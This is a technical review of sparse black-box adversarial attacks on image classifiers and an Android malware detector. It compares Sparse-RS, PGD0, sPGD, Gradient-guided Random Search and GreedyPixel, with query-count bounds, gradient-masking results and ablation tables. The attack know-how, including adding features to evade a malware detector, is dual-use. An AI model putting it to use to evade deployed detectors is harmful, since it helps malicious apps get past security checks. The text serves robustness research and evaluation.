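PGD0 moves to a new image after every step, even if the loss has risen, while Sparse-RS checks the loss and rejects changes that make it worse. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calculates how much this difference matters when the gradient contains no information. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, and an attacker who may change 20 pixels needs 10 helpful ones among them. An attack that accepts every step has at most about a 1 in 70 million chance of reaching 10 at each step.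 An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

Each successful swap in the second attack makes the next success easier, because the helpful pixels found so far stay in the set. The calculation assumes that every helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, whatever else has changed. The paper supports this at least for single swaps on real networks, where the measured effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and removing the other.

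### How many queries random search needs

Croce and colleagues derive a similar result for a linear classifier. Their proof assumes that each pixel is either changed or left alone, and that each change has a fixed effect on the margin. Suppose the image has $N$ pixels and the attacker will accept any $k$ of the $m$ best pixels.

If the current set contains $i$ pixels from the best $m$, a random swap removes one of the others with probability $(k-i)/k$. It brings in a good pixel with probability $(m-i)/(N-k)$. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a query increases the number of good pixels, and the average wait is one divided by that chance. Adding up the waits from no good pixels to $k$ gives

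$$\mathbb{E}[t] = k(N-k)\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)} \;<\; k(N-k)\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}.$$

For an ImageNet picture with $N = 50{,}176$, a budget of $k = 50$, and $m = 5{,}000$ acceptable pixels, the bound on the right is about 3,000 queries and the exact sum is about 2,270. The search needs about 10 queries to find the first acceptable pixel and about 500 to find the last, because by then almost every swap removes a pixel that is already acceptable.

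If the attacker insisted on exactly the best 50 pixels, the average would rise to about 4.1 million queries, while testing every pixel separately would take only about 50,000. Random search takes fewer queries than that once the attacker accepts any of the best 265 or so.

However, most of this saving comes from accepting an approximate answer, which an attacker can also do without swapping pixels. In the same linear model, one query that changes a single pixel is enough to measure that pixel's effect exactly. About one pixel in ten belongs to the best 5,000, so testing about 500 random pixels finds about 50 of them, with less than a quarter of the queries that random search needs. The bound therefore doesn't show that random search is better than measuring pixels individually, only that it can work with a practical number of queries.

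Any advantage random search has over such measurements must come from the ways real networks differ from this model. Changing a pixel may have a different effect once 49 others have changed than it does on the original photograph, and Sparse-RS always tests the whole set together. CornerSearch offers some support for this, because it broke fewer images than Sparse-RS even though it used about 400,000 queries to test the pixels and another 200,000 to test combinations. Its way of combining pixels may also explain the result.

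The bound also doesn't account for colour. If only one of the eight extreme colours worked for each pixel, finding a good change would take eight times as long, or about 18,000 queries. In practice, the attack needs far fewer queries than either figure, with a median of 88 on the VGG, because most images are misclassified long before all 50 pixels are good choices.

### Binary features

Croce and colleagues also attacked a malware detector, where estimated gradients should have a better chance. The detector describes each Android app by 545,333 features, each present or absent, and passes them through a network with one hidden layer. To keep the apps working, the attacker could only add features, and only from a group of 233,727. The attacker could add at most 80 or 160 features, with 10,000 queries.

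Adding a feature always changes a 0 to a 1, so the attacker has no colours to choose and every candidate feature can change by the same amount. Ranking features by gradient therefore gives the same order as ranking them by gradient times possible change. JSMA-CE and PGD0 both estimated the gradient at the unaltered app and kept adding to that estimate, whereas on ImageNet PGD0 had started a new estimate at each step.

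Sparse-RS still did best at both budgets, but its lead was large only at low query counts. Croce and colleagues suggest that the early estimates were too inaccurate to identify the most useful features. The gap may have narrowed later because a few features dominated the gradient. By the earlier rule for equal entries, 80 dominant features would stand out from the noise after about 2,100 patterns, or 4,200 queries. If the gradient were spread evenly over all 545,333 features, 10,000 queries would give a cosine of only about 0.1, and the ranking would remain poor. Croce and colleagues do not report how concentrated the gradient was, so this explanation is a guess.

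### How fair the comparison was

The Sparse-RS paper also introduced the black-box versions of PGD0 and JSMA-CE that it compares against, so its results call for some caution. It did tune the competing attacks, including a grid search over ZO-ADMM's settings and a separately chosen step size for PGD0 with estimated gradients. Sparse-RS itself needs little tuning. Its one free setting, which controls how many pixels it swaps at first, could vary from 0.01 to 1 with only a slight loss of success at the top of the range.

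ZO-ADMM and CornerSearch both look for the smallest successful perturbation, so a test with a fixed budget puts them at a disadvantage. But perturbations slightly over the limit don't explain ZO-ADMM's result, because it still fooled only 17% of the VGG images when the limit was 150. The white-box attacks PDPGD and FMN also look for small perturbations, and they did well under a fixed limit. With 50 colour values on the VGG, robust error was 89.6% for PDPGD and 83.8% for FMN, compared with 92.8% for Sparse-RS and 32.6% for ZO-ADMM. PGD0 is designed for a fixed budget, so it doesn't have this disadvantage.

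The choice of estimator is a more serious limitation. On ImageNet, PGD0 and JSMA-CE both used random directions, which in the earlier calculation were about four times worse for choosing colour values than measuring a random subset of them one at a time. CornerSearch tests pixels individually, but it tests all of them, which takes 40 times the normal query budget. Croce and colleagues did not try an attack that measures a few thousand random pixels and changes the best ones.

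The comparison shows that Sparse-RS is a better attack than the estimated-gradient attacks, but not how much of the gap would remain if those attacks also rejected bad changes. Sparse-RS differs from them both in how it proposes pixels and in whether it rejects bad changes. The comparison didn't include an attack that uses an estimated gradient to propose swaps and the measured loss to accept or reject them.

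### Whether later attacks repeated the test

Most later work uses Sparse-RS or a newer search method as the black-box baseline and omits estimated gradients. *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) proposes SA-MOO, an evolutionary attack that lowers the loss until the image is misclassified and then reduces the L2 distance. The paper mentions the black-box versions of PGD0 and JSMA, but compares SA-MOO only with a modified Sparse-RS and three white-box attacks.

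In SA-MOO, each colour value either stays the same or changes by +1 or −1, so the squared L2 distance before clipping to the valid range equals the number of changed colour values. SA-MOO can therefore use L2 in place of the count. With up to 150 pixels and 5,000 queries, SA-MOO succeeded on 97.6% of images on an ImageNet ResNet, changing 131 pixels on average. The modified Sparse-RS succeeded on 96.9%, changing 134. On MobileNet, a smaller network, SA-MOO changed 113 pixels on average and the modified Sparse-RS changed 135.

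BruSLeAttack (2024), by Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, uses Bayesian search to choose which pixels to change. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes it as the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks and uses it to test defences. In its test with unlimited changes per pixel, *GreedyPixel* (2025) compares its own attack only with BruSLeAttack, citing BruSLeAttack's higher success rates than older methods such as the one-pixel attack. Neither paper's reason for choosing BruSLeAttack involves estimated gradients, and it is unclear whether BruSLeAttack's own evaluation included them.

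The 2026 papers did not repeat the test either. Zhou and colleagues consider score-based attacks unsuitable baselines for their label-only method, because a list of scores contains more information than a label. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares Sparse-RS with attacks that have true gradients. Earlier, De Vazelhes and colleagues compared their estimated-gradient attack, SZOHT, only with L1 methods, so there is no direct comparison between SZOHT and Sparse-RS.

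*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers small parts of the image with coloured rectangles, and compares this attack with three other black-box patch attacks, none of which estimates a gradient. One of its ablations is relevant to JSMA-CE, which cannot undo a choice. On a ResNet, with a coverage threshold of 1% of the image, the attack succeeded on 64.0% of images when it only added rectangles, and on 84.6% when it then replaced earlier rectangles with better ones. Some of the gain may come from extra queries, since the version without revision stopped as soon as it had placed its rectangles.

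## When even the true gradient picks the wrong pixels

Noise explains many of the failures described so far, but JSMA-CE and PGD0 did worse than random search even with exact gradients. Such attacks show which errors a black-box attacker would still face if estimation were perfect. One of these errors arises because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a sparse attack usually moves a pixel's colours all the way to black or white.

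### A colour value whose effect levels off

In the five-value example, the margin was 1 and the full changes had effects of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that the effect of value 1 now levels off, so that raising it by $t$ lowers the margin by

$$0.3\,(1 - e^{-3t}).$$

The slope at $t=0$ is still 0.9, so the gradient at the original image hasn't changed. But raising value 1 by its full range now lowers the margin by only 0.285. An attacker who changes the two steepest values lowers it by 0.885 in total and fails, while changing values 2 and 3 would lower it by 1.1. Ranking by slope times room doesn't help, because every value has the same room. A better gradient estimate doesn't help either, because 0.9 is the exact slope.

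Recomputing the gradient after the change does help. With values 1 and 2 fully changed, the slope of value 1 has fallen to 0.045, while value 3's is still 0.5. Carlini and Wagner's removal rule, which multiplies each change by its current slope, gives 0.045 for value 1 and 0.6 for value 2. The attacker should therefore restore value 1 and change value 3 instead, which is correct. The rule underestimates the actual effect of restoring value 1, which is 0.285, but it ranks values 1 and 2 correctly.

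The removal rule can also fail. If the effect of value 1 were $0.9(1-e^{-10t})$, the full change would lower the margin by 0.9, but the slope at the end would be only 0.0004. The rule would then restore the most useful value first.

### A bound on the error

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a limit on how wrong the gradient can be about a single pixel. Let $g_i$ be the gradient's entries for pixel $i$, $v$ the change to its colours and $\Delta m$ the resulting change in the margin. Then

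$$|\Delta m - g_i\cdot v| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}.$$

$C$ is the number of colour values per pixel, normally three. The curvature $\lambda_i$ is the most that the pixel's gradient can change per unit of change in its colours. In the proof, once the pixel has moved a fraction $t$ of the way from its old colours to its new ones, its gradient has changed by at most $\lambda_i t\|v\|_2$. Adding up the resulting errors along the path gives a total of at most $\lambda_i\|v\|_2^2/2$, and $\|v\|_2^2$ cannot exceed $C$ because no colour value can move by more than 1.

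The error bound grows with the square of the change. If the attacker moves a pixel's colours by 1/255 instead of 1, the predicted effect is 255 times smaller, but the bound on the error is 65,025 times smaller. A gradient that is accurate enough for small changes can therefore still be a poor predictor of the effect of one full-size change.

Let $\Phi_i$ be the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts for pixel $i$, which is slope times room summed over its colours. Changing pixel $i$ is certain to lower the margin if $\Phi_i > \lambda_i C/2$, and pixel $i$ is certain to be a better choice than pixel $j$ if $\Phi_i - \Phi_j > (\lambda_i+\lambda_j)C/2$. In the example above, $C$ is 1 and the curvature of value 1 is 2.7, so the error bound for value 1 is 1.35, while the actual error is 0.615. The gradient predicts that changing value 1 lowers the margin by only 0.4 more than changing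 value 3, so the bound does not guarantee their order, and the predicted order is wrong.

An attacker can't easily use the bound as a test, because the curvature is unknown. Many image networks also contain ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, so the bound strictly applies only between jumps. The paper therefore measures the gradient's accuracy directly instead of estimating $\lambda_i$.

### How well exact gradients predict full-size changes

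The measurements cover 12 CIFAR-10 networks and 5 ImageNet networks. Nine of the CIFAR-10 and four of the ImageNet networks come from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that resist attacks. Two more, sAT and sTRADES, were trained against Sparse-PGD, a gradient attack described below. The remaining two have no defence.

For each network, the experiment ran a sparse search on 64 images and stopped it just before step 1,000, when the search had not yet broken any of them. It then changed each unchanged pixel to the extreme colour indicated by the gradient, and restored each changed pixel. The table compares the predicted effects with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

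| Networks | Adding a pixel: size of effect | Adding a pixel: rank order | Removing a pixel: rank order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine robust | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT and sTRADES | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| ImageNet, four robust | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| ImageNet, undefended | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |

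The exact gradient is a poor guide to which pixel to add, and on four of the 17 networks its ranking is no better than chance or is reversed. The top of the ranking is especially unreliable on robust ImageNet networks. On one ResNet-18, the 0.1% of pixels with the highest scores, about 50 pixels, should have lowered the margin by 0.074 each on average, but they raised it by 0.020. The paper concludes that the pixels with the largest gradients are also the least linear. Sorting brings the largest errors to the top, as it does with noise, but more queries don't reduce these errors.

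On ImageNet, the gradient is much better at choosing which changed pixel to restore than which new pixel to change. The bound doesn't explain this, since restoring a pixel can alter its value by as much as changing one. This may be because the search kept the changed pixels that helped, so their effects differ more than those of the thousands of unchanged pixels, most of which hardly matter.

These figures may also understate how useful the gradient is earlier in an attack. By step 1,000, the search has already succeeded on the easy images and found many of the good pixels. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, swaps drawn loosely from the gradient's ranking improved the margin 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's random swaps before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000. On the three robust convolutional ImageNet networks, the ratio fell from 1.2–2.2 to 0.5–0.8,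 so by then random swaps improved the margin more often.

### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, designed a gradient attack that avoids some of PGD0's problems. The attack, sPGD for short, stores a colour change $p$ for every pixel and a mask $m$ that is 1 for the $k$ pixels in use and 0 elsewhere, so that the perturbation is $\delta = p\odot m$. A running score $s_i$ for each pixel determines the mask, which always selects the $k$ highest scores. At every step the attack moves the colours according to the sign of the gradient and updates the scores:

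$$s \leftarrow s + \beta\,\frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad u_i = \sigma'(s_i)\sum_{c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_{ic}}\,p_{ic}.$$

Here $L$ is a loss that the attack tries to raise, $\beta$ is the step size and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The sum is a gradient-based estimate of how the loss would change if pixel $i$ were switched on with its stored colours. Because the scores add up over many steps, a useful pixel can eventually enter the mask through a series of small increases, whereas PGD0 discards small changes at every step. If the mask stays the same for three steps without success, sPGD draws new random scores.

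One version of the attack updates the stored colours only for the pixels in use, and the other also updates the rest. Sparse-AutoAttack, the standard test, runs both versions and Sparse-RS for up to 10,000 iterations each, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

In the example above, sPGD would soon replace value 1 with value 3, because it recomputes the gradient at every step. But it moves to each new mask without checking whether the loss has improved, so it can cycle between masks. Suppose value 4 behaves exactly like value 1, and value 3 has a slope of 0.45, so that values 2 and 3 together still reach 1.05. A simplified version of sPGD adds up the slopes and always changes the two values with the highest totals. Value 2 soon stays in the mask permanently, while values 1 and 4 alternate in the other place, because each has a slope of 0.9 when outside the mask and 0.045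 when inside it. Each gains an average of 0.47 per step, more than value 3's 0.45, so value 3 never gets a lasting place. Because the mask keeps changing, the rule for drawing new scores would never apply.

An attack that checks the margin escapes this cycle. With values 1 and 2 changed, the margin is 0.115. Exchanging value 1 for value 4 leaves the margin unchanged, so the attack rejects the swap. Exchanging value 1 for value 3 lowers it to −0.05, and the attack succeeds.

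### Gradient masking in sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu also used sPGD to train the networks sAT and sTRADES. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested attacks on both networks with a budget of 20 pixels. sPGD left 75% to 84% of images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left 35% on one network and 61% on the other. Zhong and Liu report nearly the same gap. This is gradient masking, since the training made the networks much harder to fool by following the gradient than by random search. PGD0 has the same problem, leaving 56.0% of images unbroken on a network trained against it, while Sparse-RS left 2.9%.

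In a more extreme case, the gradient attack chose the wrong pixels. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbations from a single step of sPGD. The network classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly and 90.4% of perturbed ones, so the attack made the images easier to classify. Sparse-AutoAttack, with the same budget of 20 pixels, made the network misclassify every image. Reducing the one-step perturbations to between 10% and 80% of their strength never brought accuracy below 69.1%, and the pixels they changed overlapped little with those changed by the successful perturbations. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack failed because it chose the wrong pixels, not because it changed them by the wrong amount.

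Zhong and Liu attribute gradient masking in sparse attacks to the set of allowed perturbations, because projecting each update back to $k$ pixels can send the attack in a very different direction from the gradient. This cannot fully explain the results for sAT and sTRADES, because the measurements above changed one pixel at a time without projection, and the gradient's ranking of the pixels was still reversed.

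Networks trained against sPGD are an unusual case, and on many others the gradient attack wins. Zhong and Liu found sPGD stronger than Sparse-RS on all the networks trained against L1 or L2 perturbations, and on XCiT, the ImageNet transformer from the previous section. The largest gaps came from photographs of traffic signs, with a budget of 600 pixels out of 50,176. On an undefended network, sPGD left 0.3% of the images unbroken and Sparse-RS left 18.0%. On a network trained against PGD0, sPGD left 0.0% and Sparse-RS left 37.6%. With larger images and budgets, random search has more possibilities to try in the same number of queries. However, comparing the attacks at equal iteration counts favours sPGD, because each of its steps takes more computation.

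On the 12 CIFAR-10 networks, which attack won depended closely on how well the gradient ranked removals. The rank correlation was at least 0.36 on the five networks where sPGD won and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won. The pattern doesn't extend to ImageNet, where Sparse-RS narrowly won on two networks with correlations of about 0.65.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches in an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, it swaps some of the changed pixels for new ones and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. The gradient influences only which swaps it tries:

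1. It draws new pixels at random, but favours those with a large predicted effect $\Phi_i$.
2. It draws pixels to restore in the same way, favouring those whose change times slope is smallest.
3. It sets each new pixel's colours to 0 or 1 according to the sign of the gradient.
4. It doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, unless it runs out of pixels to try.

GRS rescales the predictions to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws a pixel with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the pixel's rescaled score. A lower temperature $T$ makes the draw follow the ranking more closely. GRS uses $T=4$ for new pixels, so a pixel that scores two standard deviations above average is only 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. It uses $T=1$ for removals, where the ranking is often more reliable.

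A high temperature also limits the damage from a useless ranking. If the scores follow a bell curve and the pixels that would help have average scores, a single-pixel proposal at $T=4$ succeeds at least 97% as often as one chosen uniformly at random. At $T=1$, this lower bound is 61%.

The table gives the percentage of test images that each attack failed to break on some of the networks. The sPGD column shows the better of that attack's two versions.

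| Network | Pixels | sPGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

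On 17 of the full evaluation's 18 main settings, GRS left at most one percentage point more images unbroken than Sparse-AutoAttack, and on eight it was significantly stronger. The exception is the L2 network in the table. GRS takes the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble. These results come from the paper that proposes GRS and use one random seed on CIFAR-10, but the attack was tuned on separate images.

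### Which parts of GRS matter

The ablation changed one part of GRS at a time. The last three rows use an earlier version of the attack that was equally strong on CIFAR-10.

| Change to the attack | Additional images left unbroken (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accept every swap | 11.5–29.2 on CIFAR-10, 9.1–24.0 on ImageNet |
| Allow repeated proposals | at most 4.0 on CIFAR-10, at most 2.0 on ImageNet |
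| Give new pixels random extreme colours | 0.9–2.5 on CIFAR-10 |
| Choose pixels uniformly | 0.5–1.3 on CIFAR-10 |
| Use no gradient at all | 1.3–5.9 on CIFAR-10 |

Checking the margin before accepting a swap helps far more than all the gradient information. This supports the paper's view that sPGD fails mainly because it accepts every step. But σ-zero (Cinà and colleagues) also accepts every step, and on two robust ImageNet networks it left fewer images unbroken than either sPGD or Sparse-RS (8.1% and 6.9%). One reason may be that σ-zero can start with too many changes and then remove the least useful, the step at which the gradient ranks pixels best on ImageNet. It also keeps the best perturbation it has found.

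A comparison on the same two networks shows that ranking new pixels contributes little. It uses the 500 images on which GRS's settings were chosen, so the figures may overstate how well the final version performs.

| Attack | Unbroken, Network 1 | Unbroken, Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| GRS, new pixels chosen uniformly | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| GRS, new pixels ranked loosely (T = 4) | 7.4% | 7.8% |
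| GRS, new pixels ranked closely (T = 1) | 13.0% | 11.0% |

Following the exact gradient closely worked worse than ignoring it when choosing new pixels. A few pixels have such extreme scores that, at a low temperature, the attack proposes almost no others. On the robust convolutional ImageNet networks, even at $T=2$, the attack effectively chooses between two of the roughly 50,000 unchanged pixels.

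On sTRADES, ranking pixels by the gradient puts both additions and removals in the wrong order on average, and the colours chosen from it are no better than chance. GRS still left 3.4 percentage points fewer images unbroken than Sparse-RS, and the paper does not explain why. Avoiding repeated proposals accounts for some of the difference, but the gradient-based choices also helped in the ablation. The gradient evidently contributes something over a whole search that averages for single pixels don't capture.

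### Borrowing a substitute model's gradient

A black-box attacker can also take the gradient from a substitute model, without querying the target. *GreedyPixel* adds up the absolute values of the substitute's three gradient entries for each pixel, sorts the pixels by this total, and tests them in that order. For each pixel, it queries the target with all eight combinations of extreme colour values and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin.

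This order may not beat a random one even when the two models' gradients point in broadly the same direction at each pixel, though the paper argues that such agreement is enough. Suppose three greyscale pixels have slopes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on the substitute and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on the target. Each pixel's slope has the same sign on both models, so the condition is fully met, but the substitute ranks the pixels in reverse order.

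An ablation measured how much the order helps when no colour value may change by more than 4/255 and the attack has 20,000 queries.

| Source of the pixel order | Success, ImageNet | Average queries, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9% | 2,220 |
| Substitute models | 57.6–60.0% | 1,997–2,052 |
| The target's true gradient | 86.1% | 1,510 |

On ImageNet, the best substitute provided about a sixth of the true gradient's improvement. On CIFAR-10, where every version eventually succeeded, it saved about a third as many queries as the true gradient did. The true gradient probably works well here because the changes are small, which makes its predictions more accurate, and because the attack may change thousands of pixels.

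The gradient's ranking of pixels is much less useful for making a few full-size changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gave GreedyPixel the target's true gradient but let it change only the top $k$ pixels. With 20 pixels, it failed to break 48% to 69% of images on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 6% to 18% for Sparse-RS. GreedyPixel finds the colours by measurement, so the choice of pixels must be responsible for much of the gap. Levelling-off effects could be a cause, but GreedyPixel also ignores how much room each pixel has to change and never replaces a pixel on its list, which could contribute too.

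With no limit on colour changes, GreedyPixel fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images, compared with 98.0% for BruSLeAttack. But BruSLeAttack could change only 50 pixels, while GreedyPixel made an average of 980 queries, enough to test about 120 pixels at eight queries each. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GreedyPixel needs fewer pixels.

Complete perturbations also transfer between models to some extent. Zhong and Liu computed 20-pixel perturbations on one undefended CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another. Perturbations from sPGD succeeded on 40% to 57% of images, and those from Sparse-RS succeeded on 28% to 37%. This suggests that a substitute model's gradient contains some information about which pixels to change when attacking the target.

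### Using these results with estimated gradients

Parts of GRS need no gradient. An attacker can check each swap with one query, as Sparse-RS does, and remember rejected pixels without extra queries. The attacker can also measure the effect of removing each changed pixel directly, with one query per pixel, which avoids the error of a first-order prediction.

Estimating the best colours is harder to justify. With uniformly chosen pixels, using the gradient's sign instead of random colours made a change succeed up to 3.0 times as often on the robust CIFAR-10 networks, and at most 1.22 times as often on ImageNet. Measuring the three signs by forward differences raises the number of queries per proposal from one to four, so the attacker would do better to use the extra three on more random proposals.

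Noise in the estimated scores would also remove most of the benefit of ranking new pixels. Suppose ranking by exact scores makes successful swaps 50% more frequent at $T=4$. If the estimated scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the exact ones and both are normally distributed, the improvement shrinks to about 9%. This figure doesn't account for the queries needed to estimate the scores.

A black-box attacker can, however, avoid the levelling-off problem by measuring larger changes. In the example, raising value 1 by 0.0001 gives its slope of 0.9, which overstates the effect of a full-size change, while raising it by 1 gives the actual effect of 0.285 for the same number of queries. Testing full-size changes one at a time can therefore rank pixels better than the exact gradient does. Since the addition and removal in a swap have nearly additive effects, an attacker could measure a few hundred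 additions and all the removals separately, then try the most promising pairs.

No one has yet tested GRS with gradients that are estimated or taken from another model, and according to its paper, it cannot replace a black-box attack where gradients are unavailable. A version that used a substitute model to propose swaps and checked each one on the target would need only one query per swap. GreedyPixel's results suggest that the gain over random proposals would be modest, but a high temperature would limit the harm from a poor substitute.
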